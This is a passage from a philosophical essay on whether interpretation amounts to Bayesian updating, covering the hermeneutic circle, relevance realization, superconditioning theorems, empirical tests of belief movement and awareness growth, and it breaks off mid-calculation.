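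One sentence is enough to show the circle:

*The young guard the harbour.*

Most readers take "the young guard" as a person and wait to hear what he did. The next two words leave that phrase without a verb, so readers go back and read "guard" as the verb and "the young" as a group of people. The meaning of "guard" and the structure of the sentence depend on each other.

The circle isn't vicious, and a Bayesian can model it. Suppose a reader who has reached "guard" gives a probability of 0.95 to its being a noun and 0.05 to its being a verb. She then reads "the harbour", which could still follow the noun, as in "the young guard the harbour employs is asleep". If the probability of "the harbour" is 0.01 after the noun and 0.4 after the verb, her credence in the verb rises to 0.68. A full stop after "harbour" rules out the noun, so her credence in the verb rises to 1. She has revised her view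 of the word and of the sentence together, and neither came first. The model can do this because it starts with a grammar that contains both structures.

Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the hermeneutic circle is. Heidegger placed it in the nature of human existence, which one critic, Hans Albert, regarded as a way of protecting the idea from criticism. Mantzavinos treats it as a fact of psychology. On this account, people understand most sentences automatically and search for an interpretation only when this fails. Wolfgang Stegmüller argued that the most important forms of the circle aren't unique to the humanities. He compared the study of a medieval love song with the study of a quasar, and found that researchers in both cases have trouble separating the facts from the background knowledge they use to test a hypothesis. He thought they could separate the two only by agreeing,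 for each hypothesis, on what to count as fact.

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Charles Taylor describes interpretation as an attempt to make sense of something unclear, either a text or something like a text. He goes further in a passage that Mantzavinos quotes, saying that the grounds for one reading "can only be other readings". That claim is too strong for the sentence about the harbour, since people who read it differently will agree about which words are on the page. It is more plausible for a friend's silence, where people may disagree about whether anything has happened that calls for interpretation.

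### The same facts from two perspectives

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes more precisely how people who agree on the facts can still differ. They can have different perspectives, where a perspective is an open-ended disposition to notice some things rather than others, explain them in certain ways and respond accordingly. A perspective provides a characterization of a person or a situation, in which some features are prominent and some are central because they explain the rest.

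Suppose two sisters know that their brother often arrives late, forgets birthdays, and turns up unasked whenever someone is ill. One sister sees the lateness as central. She thinks he is careless and visits to make up for it. The other sees the visits as central and thinks he is late because he can't refuse anyone who asks for help. When he misses a lunch, the first sister sees more carelessness, while the second wonders who needed his help.

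The sisters differ partly in credence. The first sister is more confident that carelessness causes the lateness, and she could be wrong. But even if she came to agree with her sister about the causes, the lateness might still be what she notices. Camp's perspectives are also partly voluntary. A person can try on a perspective she doesn't endorse, as readers of novels often do, but she can't adopt a credence of 0.9 just to see what it is like. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, finds a similar freedom in seeing aspects, which he describes as a more or less creative projection of sense onto an object.

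Bayesians can account for differences in attention by using decision theory to work out which questions are worth the effort of asking. This works once someone has listed the questions. On this account, two people with the same credences today can have very different ones in a year because they have looked for different things.

### Deciding what is relevant

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend the view to all living things. They adopt the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where someone has specified the options and outcomes in advance, and large worlds, where nobody has. Inference works in small worlds, but organisms live in a large one, so they must work out what is relevant before they can make inferences. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.

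Relevance depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly feels the water's thickness but has to deal with how it flows.

Jaeger and colleagues' main argument is a regress. To solve a problem by formal search, an agent needs a limited set of options to search through. If it chooses that set by another formal search, it needs a set of possible sets, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because to recognise that a rule works for its kind of situation, the agent must already have picked out the relevant features. They add that nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and that relevant things share no property from which one could derive the list. They conclude that relevance realization isn't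 a computation.

The regress shows that an agent can't choose every frame by inference from a wider one, but the conclusion about computation is harder to accept. Evolution can stop the regress by producing an animal that responds only to certain features. The water beetle larva's eye spot, for example, limits what the larva can respond to, so no search is needed. An algorithm with a fixed set of inputs stops the regress in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues answer that an algorithm gets its frame from a programmer, whereas an organism has its own goals because it must keep itself alive. They say it uses these goals to cope with situations that neither it nor its ancestors have met. This difference may be important, but the regress doesn't establish it.

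Two years earlier, Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke had argued that predictive processing can explain how agents find what is relevant. Vervaeke also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, a transcribed interview with Vervaeke, summarises their thesis as being that trade-offs in precision weighting are central to the ability to ignore most things intelligently.

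Precision is the inverse of variance and measures how reliable the brain expects a prediction error to be. *Metacognitive Feelings* compares a clear road by day with a foggy road at night. Suppose a driver expects the road to bend by 10 degrees, but it looks straight. If what she sees gets four times the weight of her expectation, as it might by day, she will estimate a bend of 2 degrees. If it gets a quarter of the weight, as it might in fog, she will estimate 8 degrees. The brain gives less weight to cues it expects to be noisy, so it doesn't have to review every possible cue. According to Jaeger and colleagues' summary, an agent also favours actions that reduce its errors quickly, and the weights shift as it balances exploring against exploiting what it knows, or a narrow focus against a wide one.

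This does answer the regress, since adjusting a weight doesn't require a search through possible frames. But reliability is different from relevance. The driver may see the number plate of a parked car clearly and have no use for it. *Memory formation as selection* draws this distinction, defining precision as estimated reliability and salience as significance to the system. The theory can't explain why the plate doesn't matter without referring to what the driver is trying to do. Jaeger and colleagues also object that precision weights presuppose goals which the theory doesn't explain. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a more recent attempt within the active inference framework, a close relative of predictive processing, and concludes that neither it nor any other framework in cognitive science solves the problem.

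It seems fair to presuppose that an adult driver has goals. The account then explains how she shifts her attention among things already in her model of the road, but not how bends, cars and fog came to be in that model.

### Is it only hypothesis testing?

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1979 that the hermeneutic method is the hypothetico-deductive method applied to meaningful material, so hermeneutics has no method of its own. An interpreter forms a hypothesis, deduces what should be true if the hypothesis is correct, and checks whether it is true. Føllesdal (1999), in *Hermeneutics and natural science*, notes that people normally count speech, writing and human actions as meaningful, and perhaps some of what animals do.

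Føllesdal's example, as Lagger explains in *Operiert die Hermeneutik des 19. Jahrhunderts tatsächlich hypothetisch-deduktiv*, is a stranger who appears twice in the last act of Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*. Peer meets him on a ship in a storm, and again while clinging to an overturned boat after the ship sinks. Critics have taken the stranger to be anxiety, death, the devil, Ibsen himself or Lord Byron. Føllesdal treats each suggestion as a hypothesis and tests it against the play and what is known of Ibsen's life. He prefers evidence that specifically fits one hypothesis to a large amount that would fit several. For instance, the stranger assures Peer that nobody dies in the middle of the fifth act, which the author would much more naturally know than Byron would.

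Føllesdal accepts that interpreters bring assumptions with them, including theories of style and literature, but he thinks they can make these explicit and test them. He sees the hermeneutic circle as the process of adjusting general assumptions and particular readings to each other until they agree, and he compares it to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium in ethics. He also allows that several readings may remain, perhaps because the author meant to leave the matter open.

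Bayesians can improve on this version. Mantzavinos describes a known flaw in the hypothetico-deductive method. Whatever confirms "the stranger is death" also confirms "the stranger is death and Ibsen disliked herring". For a Bayesian, evidence that doubles the probability of the first claim also doubles that of the second, if his taste in herring is irrelevant. But the second claim was already less probable, and the evidence doesn't change the probability that Ibsen disliked herring. Bayes' rule also compares rival hypotheses by how well each predicts the text, whereas critics have complained that Føllesdal's method provides no way to choose between them.

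The best reply on behalf of the fourth view is that Føllesdal starts too late, with five readings that critics had already proposed. Folde (2016), in *Interpretation and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method*, stresses that the method concerns how people justify a hypothesis, not where it comes from. The remark about the fifth act counts as evidence only for a reader who finds it odd that a character should know he is in a play. Someone who takes it as a passing joke has nothing to explain. Folde defends only the modest claim that one can reconstruct the justification of *some* interpretive hypotheses, among other things, as hypothetico-deductive. He thinks this falls short of what Føllesdal wanted to show, that interpreting literature in general is a scientific activity.

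Føllesdal's followers can answer that scientists don't get their hypotheses from the method of hypothesis and test either, and that nobody concludes from this that physics rests on something more. This reply preserves his claim that the humanities and the sciences share a method. But it doesn't help show that interpretation is only updating, because in both fields somebody still has to see the material in a certain way before there is anything to test. As Føllesdal says, an interpreter can turn any one of her assumptions into a hypothesis, but she has to rely on other assumptions while she tests it.

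### A regress of interpretations

Wittgenstein supplies the most serious objection to the idea that interpretation always comes first. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher asks a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can explain what she meant, but the pupil can interpret the words of her explanation in an unexpected way too.

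If understanding a sign always required interpreting it, and each interpretation were another sign, nobody would ever understand anything. In section 201, Wittgenstein concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". People show that they have grasped a rule in how they follow it or go against it from case to case. He suggests keeping the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

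This defeats any theory on which a mind understands a signal by translating it into inner sentences that need translating in turn. It does not apply to Heidegger's carpenter, who understands a hammer by knowing how to use one, or to Camp's perspectives, which are dispositions and not further descriptions. The fourth view is therefore compatible with Wittgenstein's conclusion, but its name fits less well, because the most basic kind of taking-as is then a trained way of responding, which Wittgenstein would not have called interpretation.

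Bayesians face the same regress and can stop it in the same way. A listener may infer from the word "fine" that his friend is annoyed, but he doesn't have to infer what his own thought means. That thought gets its content from its connections with what he perceives and does. Schwarz's robot likewise updates on its labels without interpreting them. On both views, the regress ends in dispositions that the agent didn't reach by reasoning.

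Wittgenstein thought that a shared practice sets a standard for those dispositions. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 has made a mistake, because that is not what people do when they add two. But he may not have broken any rule of probability, since those rules allow priors on which the series changes at 1000.

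## Whether every reinterpretation can be represented as conditioning

In its exact form, the objection that interpreting is "just rearrangement of probabilities" claims that whenever an agent's credences shift, conditionalizing on some proposition would have produced the same shift. She may never have had a credence in that proposition, so describing her shift this way may require adding it to her list of possibilities. Philosophers call this kind of description superconditioning. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) traces the idea to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who proved in 1982 exactly when it works.

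### A single change of mind

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.9 that a colleague's remark at a party was kind and 0.1 that it was mockery. On the way home she goes over it again, hears it differently and ends up with 0.2 and 0.8. Nobody has told her anything new. To represent this as conditionalization, one adds a proposition E and divides her original credences between the cases where E is true and the cases where it is false:

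| | E | Not E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.025 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| Mockery | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |

Conditionalizing on E removes the "not E" column and leaves 0.025 ÷ 0.125, or 0.2, for "kind" and 0.8 for "mockery". The probability of E can be at most 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, because "mockery" must make up 0.8 of it and the prior probability of "mockery" was only 0.1. A less probable E would also work. If its probability were 0.05, for example, the cells in the E column would be 0.01 for "kind" and 0.04 for "mockery".

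The general result follows the same reasoning. One can represent a shift from credences P to credences P′ as conditionalization in a larger space if and only if there is a fixed number B such that, for every possibility ω:

P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

In the example, the smallest B that works is 8. With finitely many possibilities, a suitable B exists unless the agent raises the probability of one of them from zero. So almost any reinterpretation, even a foolish one, can be represented as conditioning.

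The condition is stricter when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone is waiting for a coin to land heads and is sure that it is fair. Her probability that the first head comes on the first toss is 1/2, on the second toss 1/4, and so on. She then becomes sure that the coin lands heads only a third of the time. Every outcome had a positive probability before and still does. But her new probability for the tenth toss is about 9 times the old one, for the fiftieth it is about 880,000 times the old one, and the ratio keeps growing. No B is large enough to bound this ratio for every toss, so she couldn't have reached her new probabilities by conditionalizing on anything with a positive probability.

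Conditionalization can't raise a possibility from zero, so it can't take the woman from certainty on Monday that the remark was kind to certainty on Friday that it was mockery. However, Huttegger shows that both states may come from a single underlying prior. If that prior gave some probability to each reading, one can represent Monday's certainty as the result of conditionalizing the prior on one proposition, and Friday's as the result of conditionalizing the same prior on another. This fits a view, introduced by Timothy Williamson and developed by Sarah Moss, that a person's credences should depend on an underlying prior and her present evidence, and not on what she believed the day before. The woman's evidence may differ on Friday because she has forgotten Monday's or gone back over the whole evening. One can't represent the change this way if the underlying prior left out the new reading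 because she hadn't thought of it.

### All the ways it could have gone

A single shift is easy to represent because the theorem ignores where else the agent might have ended up. Huttegger considers the whole set of credences, or posteriors, that an agent might have after an experience. He asks when one can represent the experience as learning which of several propositions is true, given that exactly one of them is. This is possible if and only if her prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors:

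P(ω) = B₁P₁(ω) + B₂P₂(ω) + …, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1

The same weights must work for every possibility. This condition is a general form of reflection. If the posteriors come from conditionalization, each weight is the probability of the corresponding proposition, and the formula follows from adding up the cases. To prove the converse, Huttegger pairs each possibility ω with a label i for each posterior Pᵢ and gives the pair (ω, i) the probability Bᵢ × Pᵢ(ω). Conditionalizing on label i then gives Pᵢ. The labels work like the imaginary propositions of Schwarz's robot and need no more content than those.

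Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.5 that the remark was kind, and that she will end at either 0.6 or 0.7. No weighted average of 0.6 and 0.7 is as low as 0.5, so the condition fails. Each shift can still be represented separately as conditioning on some proposition, but the two propositions can't be a pair of which exactly one is true. She is also open to the kind of sure loss Lewis described. Before her walk she would sell a $100 bet on kindness for $50, and afterwards she would buy it back for $60 or $70.

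The man who received the text message "fine" meets the condition if he might commit to either reading, because the two results average to his prior of 0.6. He would violate it if he always took the word as assent, because his probability would then always rise to 0.86. So the condition excludes wishful interpretation that always favors the same reading, but it allows an agent to commit to a single reading.

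Huttegger applies the same condition to two people who disagree. Suppose two sisters will each learn something private about their brother. Depending on what they learn, one will have a credence of 0.2 or 0.4 that he is careless, and the other 0.6 or 0.7. No single prior is a weighted average of each pair, so the sisters can't have started with the same credences and just learned different things. Whatever they learned, the second sister would pay the first $50 for a bet that pays $100 if he is careless, and the first would accept. Huttegger shows that such a bet exists exactly when a common prior doesn't. If the first sister could instead end up at 0.2 or 0.65, both could have started at 0.62.

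The weights in the formula need not match how often the agent reaches each posterior. Suppose the man waiting for his friend in Isaacs and Russell's café example becomes certain when she comes in and stays at 1/2 when a stranger does. His prior of 1/2 is an average of 1 and 1/2 only if the 1 gets zero weight, but he becomes certain half the time. His credence can rise but never fall, and on average it ends at 0.75. Bernhard Salow showed that in cases like this, people can rig an inquiry in favour of what they would like to believe. Huttegger takes this as a reason to doubt that such cases are genuine learning. Isaacs and Russell's own plan avoids the problem because the man's credence goes to 2/3 three times out of four and to 0 otherwise, which averages 1/2.

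### An agent who is wrong about what she will read

Double updating has a similar but less obvious flaw. In Fryer and colleagues' example, the agent who starts with a credence of 3/4 in A moves to 6/7 if she stores her first signal as *a* and to 3/5 if she stores it as *b*.

Fryer and colleagues don't discuss whether one can represent this as conditionalization, but one can work it out from their figures. Her prior of 3/4 is an average of 6/7 and 3/5, with a weight of 7/12, or 0.58, on 6/7. Superconditioning therefore works. But if her prior is accurate, a clear *a* arrives 29% of the time and an ambiguous signal 50% of the time, and she stores both as *a*. She reaches 6/7 in 79% of cases, not 58%:

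| What she stores | Her new credence in A | How often this would happen if she stored only clear signals | How often it happens | Credence of an observer who knows her habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.86 | 58% | 79% | 0.79 |
| *b* | 0.60 | 42% | 21% | 0.60 |

Her credence in A starts at 0.75, but after one signal it averages 0.80, weighted by how often she actually stores each signal. If she knew these frequencies, she would expect her confidence in A to rise. The credences of the observer, who treats a stored *a* as weaker evidence than she does, average 0.75. The agent updates correctly on a stored *b*, because she stores a signal as *b* only when it is clear.

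The agent has the same credences as someone who conditionalizes correctly but has a mistaken model of how her stored signals arise, which economists call a misspecified model. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser have studied when one can represent a non-Bayesian updating rule this way. They distinguish an agent's rule for revising her beliefs from her forecast of her future beliefs. In this example, a forecast of 58% and 42% fits her rule perfectly but is false.

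### Testing people without knowing how they read signals

An outsider trying to detect such mistakes usually doesn't know how a person interprets the signals she receives. Experimenters face this problem because their tests of how people update also depend on what people assume about the experiment. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that without restrictions on those assumptions, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including apparent overconfidence and beliefs that hardly move. For example, someone who becomes more opposed to the death penalty after reading a study in its favour may suspect that the experimenters picked the best study they could find, and that even this one is weak.

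Shmaya and Yariv also showed that standard updating can be tested if the experiment limits what participants can assume. Researchers can plausibly do this by generating the information during the session. Suppose participants watch someone draw a ball that must be red or green. A participant whose credence in a hypothesis would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after red and to 0.7 after green violates reflection, whatever he thinks the colours mean.

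In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019, final version 2021), Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that uses only a series of someone's credences about a yes-or-no question, so the researcher doesn't need to know the signals. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is greatest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

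They illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts with a probability of 0.25, where her uncertainty is 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails and her probability drops to 0, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty, all of which is gone after the two tosses.

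For a step from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A Bayesian's expected p′ is p, so the expected difference is zero. The average is above zero if people tend to drift back towards 0.5 and below zero if they tend to drift towards the extremes. If a step starts at 0.5, the difference is zero whatever p′ is, so the test can't detect any mistake in that step.

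The double updater fails this test. If A is true in three quarters of the cases where an agent like her starts at 3/4, her first signal produces an average movement of 0.014 and an average reduction in uncertainty of 0.041. She becomes more certain than the change in her belief warrants. Augenblick and Rabin find that a strong enough confirmation bias has the same effect in their simple model of it.

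They applied the test to three large sets of predictions:

| Source | Data | Movement ÷ reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who forecast geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 events | 1.20 |
| The baseball website FanGraphs, 2006–2010 | 926,083 predictions from 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, 2006–2014 | 7.4 million prices from 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

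The volunteers changed their minds 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they resolved. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a credence of 0.5. Excess movement also seems to be a stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second. In the betting market, movement was close to equal to the reduction in uncertainty, especially after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

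On average, then, the volunteers made the opposite mistake to the double updater's. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, excess movement occurs when people overreact to news or underweight their prior beliefs. The kind of news the volunteers received may partly explain the result. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most daily news about a distant political event is presumably a weak signal. Some of the volunteers may still have been double updating, since only 64% showed excess movement and opposite errors may offset each other in the average.

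The FanGraphs result shows that a failed test reveals little about the cause of the failure. The algorithm's estimates move slightly too little, but it produces them by looking up how often teams in similar situations won in the past, not by interpreting anything the way a person interprets a remark. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several ways this could go wrong. Suppose that teams leading 2–0 always win and teams leading 2–1 win 75% of the time. An algorithm that considers only the current score will go from certainty to 75% when the other side scores, because it ignores the fact that the team once led 2–0.

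A person can also pass the test despite some errors of interpretation. Someone who ignores certain signals but conditionalizes correctly on the rest has the same credences as a Bayesian who never received the ignored signals. Someone who watches the wrong baseball game and updates perfectly on what she sees also passes, but only until researchers add the real result to the end of her series.

### A prior that explains anything

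In a footnote, Fryer and colleagues go further and say that no experiment can really reject Bayesian updating. A participant might have a prior about much more than the experimenters asked, and given that prior, the summaries she read in those circumstances might support the belief she ends up with. They conclude that their results can rule out only that participants had priors on just the single question they were asked about and updated only those.

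The theorem of Diaconis and Zabell explains why experiments like the one by Fryer and colleagues are so easy to reconcile with conditioning. They observed only one shift per person on each topic, and a suitable E always exists for a single shift if the person gave every possibility some credence at the start. To detect a violation of reflection, they would have had to know what the same person would have believed if the summaries had been different.

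Augenblick and Rabin's test gets around this by combining many predictions, but it assumes that a Bayesian has an initial credence matching the objective probability of the event and a correct model of how the signals arise. An agent with a false model can conditionalize flawlessly and still fail the test, as the double updater does. So the test can reject only the combined claim that people conditionalize and are right about the signals they will get, and a defender of Bayesian updating can always give up the second part.

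This defence is consistent, but it becomes less plausible as the evidence accumulates. The forecasters each made an average of 119 forecasts about some 55 events. A Bayesian who was merely unsure how to interpret the news would have had many chances to learn that her credences kept swinging too far, and to adjust. The trait persisted, which suggests that many of them didn't. The only reason to suppose that they began with a prior too firm for this experience to shift would be to save the theory. Someone who supposes this can no longer cite people's behaviour as evidence that they are Bayesian, since any other behaviour would have fitted the theory equally well.

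### What a representation shows

Huttegger is cautious about what superconditioning can justify. He thinks a shift that violates reflection can't be rational learning, because no set of propositions could describe what the agent learned. But satisfying reflection is at best necessary for rational learning, and he grants that the propositions in the larger space might be "mere mathematical artifacts".

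In one of his examples, an agent will end up in one of two states of belief. In each state, she gives a probability of 0.1 to being in that state and 0.9 to being in the other. She will be badly wrong about which state she is in, but it is easy to find a prior that is a weighted average of the two states, so superconditioning works.

But an E with no content can't be assessed. If the woman with the colleague had remembered that he rolled his eyes as he spoke, a friend could ask whether he really did, and whether he does that when he is teasing people he likes. If all anyone can say about E is that its probability was at most 1/8, the friend has nothing to ask about. The theorem shows that her new credences fit together with her old ones, but not that she had any reason to hear the remark as mockery.

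Superconditioning does help with an older dispute about norms. David Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent always has a proposition that captures her evidence, and that Jeffrey's rule is advice for people who fall short of this ideal. Huttegger replies that if a person's Jeffrey shifts satisfy reflection, there is an ideal counterpart who reaches the same credences by conditionalizing. The person's lack of such a proposition is then no sign of irrationality. The histopathologist who can't say which features of the cells convinced her may be in this position.

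We can infer even less from the theorems about what happens in a mind. Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose credences shift in ways that its engineer can't describe as conditionalization. He suggested that it might nevertheless be conditionalizing on propositions in a machine language that the engineer can't read. Huttegger points out that this is possible only if the shifts satisfy reflection. That constraint is useful, but an agent may satisfy reflection without any such hidden layer, as the double updater does.

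An agent's expressed credences can also violate Bayes' rule while her hidden credences follow it. *Divisible Updating* describes agents whose actual beliefs are distorted versions of "shadow" beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent's expressed odds are always the square of her shadow odds. If she expresses a credence of 0.8, her shadow credence is 2/3. A signal that is correct two thirds of the time will move her shadow credence to 0.8 or 0.5, and her expressed credence to 0.94 or 0.5. By her shadow beliefs, the favourable signal has a probability of 5/9. Her shadow credence after the signal therefore averages 2/3, the same as before, but her expressed credence averages 0.75, down from 0.8, so she appears to overreact.

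Other mechanisms could account for the same kind of data. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, also starts from people's priors and posteriors, but explains departures from Bayes' rule by supposing that people have several priors at once. We can't tell which of these processes occurred just from people's credences before and after a signal. In their missile experiment, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton collected more informative data by also asking some participants how probable each reading was.

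## Carrying beliefs and goals into new concepts

A man finds an unsigned postcard on his doormat. His credence is 0.6 that his cousin sent it and 0.4 that an old colleague did. Then it occurs to him that somebody may have meant it for the woman who lived in the flat before him. Neither conditionalization nor superconditioning can produce this change, because he had no credence in the new possibility. Philosophers call it awareness growth when an agent comes to consider possibilities that its credences did not cover before.

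### Keeping the old odds

The best-known rule for such cases comes from two economists. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the odds between the old possibilities should stay fixed. If A and B are two of them, then:

new credence in A ÷ new credence in B = old credence in A ÷ old credence in B

Suppose the man gives the new possibility a credence of 0.2. He divides the remaining 0.8 between the other two at the old odds of 3 to 2, which gives 0.48 for his cousin and 0.32 for his colleague. If he then notices his own name on the card and rules out the previous tenant, conditionalization returns those credences to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs ordinary updating backwards.

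Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The main one is that discovering a new possibility shouldn't change which of two bets an agent prefers if both pay the same when that possibility is true. Suppose the man cares only about his average winnings. Before he thinks of the previous tenant, a bet that pays $40 if the card is from his cousin and a bet that pays $60 if it is from his colleague are each worth $24 to him. Neither pays anything if the card was for the previous tenant, so he should still be indifferent between them after he thinks of that possibility. With probabilities of 0.48 for the cousin and 0.32 for the colleague, each bet is worth $19.20. If the odds of cousin to colleague were anything other than 3 to 2, he would prefer one of the bets.

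The rule doesn't determine the figure of 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesians don't explain where an agent's prior comes from either. That is true, but a Bayesian needs a prior only at the start, whereas this agent needs another figure every time it thinks of something new.

In their model, each possibility specifies the outcome of every action the agent could take, so two actions and two outcomes give four possibilities. In expansion, the agent discovers a third outcome, as Columbus did when he reached a continent he hadn't considered. There are then nine possibilities, including the original four. In refinement, the agent discovers a third action instead, which splits each original possibility in two and makes eight. The rule then keeps the odds between the original possibilities the same, each taken as a whole.

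Later work relaxes the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) allows the agent to be uncertain how to interpret a newly noticed proposition, so becoming aware of it can increase her uncertainty. It can also matter who brings up the new possibility. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one party to a contract may mention a possibility for strategic reasons. Once the other party knows about it, she keeps the old odds only among the kinds of partner she still can't rule out.

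### Two cases with the same starting credences

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no rule of this kind can be right in general. In her first case, a guest is staying in a flat that his friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a credence of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. He thinks Bob is the only tenant, so his credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to him that there may be another tenant.

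In the second case, a woman is watching someone toss a fair ten-pence coin. She believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she has a credence of 0.5 in heads, in tails and in the lion. Then she realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If each of them gives the new possibility a credence of 0.2, the reasonable results are different:

| Case | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility | Second and new together |
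|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | Landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | Another tenant: 0.2 | A tenant: 0.6 |
| Coin | Heads: 0.5 | Lion: 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 | Tails: 0.5 |

The guest keeps the odds between the landlord and Bob, and becomes more confident that the singer is a tenant. The woman keeps the odds between heads and tails, and becomes less confident in the lion. If either kept all the old odds, the new possibility would get no credence. The guest, for instance, would have to stay exactly as confident that the singer is Bob as that the singer is a tenant. Since the two people's credences were exactly parallel beforehand, those credences alone can't determine which odds to keep.

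Mahtani explains this by saying that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. A first-time guest would be mildly surprised, but a close friend who had stayed in the small flat many times would be astonished, even though he had never thought of another tenant either. If such attitudes amount to credences, some apparent cases of awareness growth are ordinary updating. Mahtani doesn't extend this account to radically new concepts, where it would be hardest to claim that the agent had an attitude all along.

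Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her examples. He divides awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises what it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to cover the result. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. In the singing case, for example, the guest has to work out how "Bob" and "a tenant" are related in the new space before he can ask which odds to keep.

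In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson show that the odds between old possibilities can change even when a new concept only splits each of them. In their example, a woman wonders whether her local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the film's foreign dialogue may be easy or difficult. She thinks the simple-minded owner would choose something easy, and she associates easy dialogue with thrillers. Suppose she first gave each genre a probability of 0.5. If she now thinks the dialogue is easy with probability 0.8, and that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, her credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

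Steele and Stefánsson argue that she could not have drawn this conclusion earlier from what she knew about the owner, because she lacked the idea of difficult dialogue, which she needed to connect the owner with the genre. They also reject the suggestion that she first adds the new distinction at the old odds and then learns something that changes them, since there is nothing for her to learn in the second step. They suggest instead that reverse Bayesianism holds when the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. This is sensible, but the agent has to understand the new possibilities before she can judge whether they are relevant.

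### "Something I have not thought of"

The man with the postcard could have protected himself by keeping some credence for an unknown explanation, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. If he starts with 0.48 for his cousin, 0.32 for his colleague and 0.2 for "something else", thinking of the previous tenant divides the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for her and 0.05 for whatever remains, and leaves his other credences unchanged.

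de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this approach. She argues that all awareness growth consists in learning to distinguish possibilities that one previously lumped together. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and considers only that it may be a novel or a collection of poems. Standard probability theory requires her to have a credence in the book's being neither, just as anyone with a credence in rain must have one in its not raining. When she comes to think of short stories, she splits "neither" into short stories and other kinds of book. No possibility comes from outside her space, so there is no expansion.

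This also helps to explain the difference between Mahtani's cases. The guest may have kept some credence for "someone else is singing", and the woman for "tails, with some other design". They would then have had different credences from the start. The woman's credence in tails would already have included the Stonehenge coins, so thinking of them would give her no reason to raise it.

Critics say nobody can assign a sensible credence to a hypothesis without knowing what it contains. De Canson replies that people sometimes know enough. For example, if a book is a gift from someone who loves experimental literature, it is probably not an ordinary novel or a book of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may have good reason to expect that nobody has formulated the true theory yet. De Canson adds that hypotheses people do understand can be just as hard to assess. Steele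 and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else" without already grasping some complete set of possibilities. They accept that an agent may consider such a vague hypothesis, but deny that rationality requires it.

Economists have used the catch-all too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that an agent who reserves an event for what she doesn't yet understand can also reason about her own unawareness. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine, and who assign them a utility in advance.

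De Canson is right that the catch-all is a legitimate hypothesis. It restores ordinary updating only in part, though, because the agent also needs a likelihood for it, as the learner who heard "dax" did. Suppose the postcard has a Lisbon postmark. The man thinks this has a probability of 0.1 whoever sent the card, including under "something else", so it doesn't change his credences. Then he thinks of the previous tenant and recalls that her family lives in Lisbon, which makes the postmark quite likely if the card was for her. With a probability of 0.5, the figures become:

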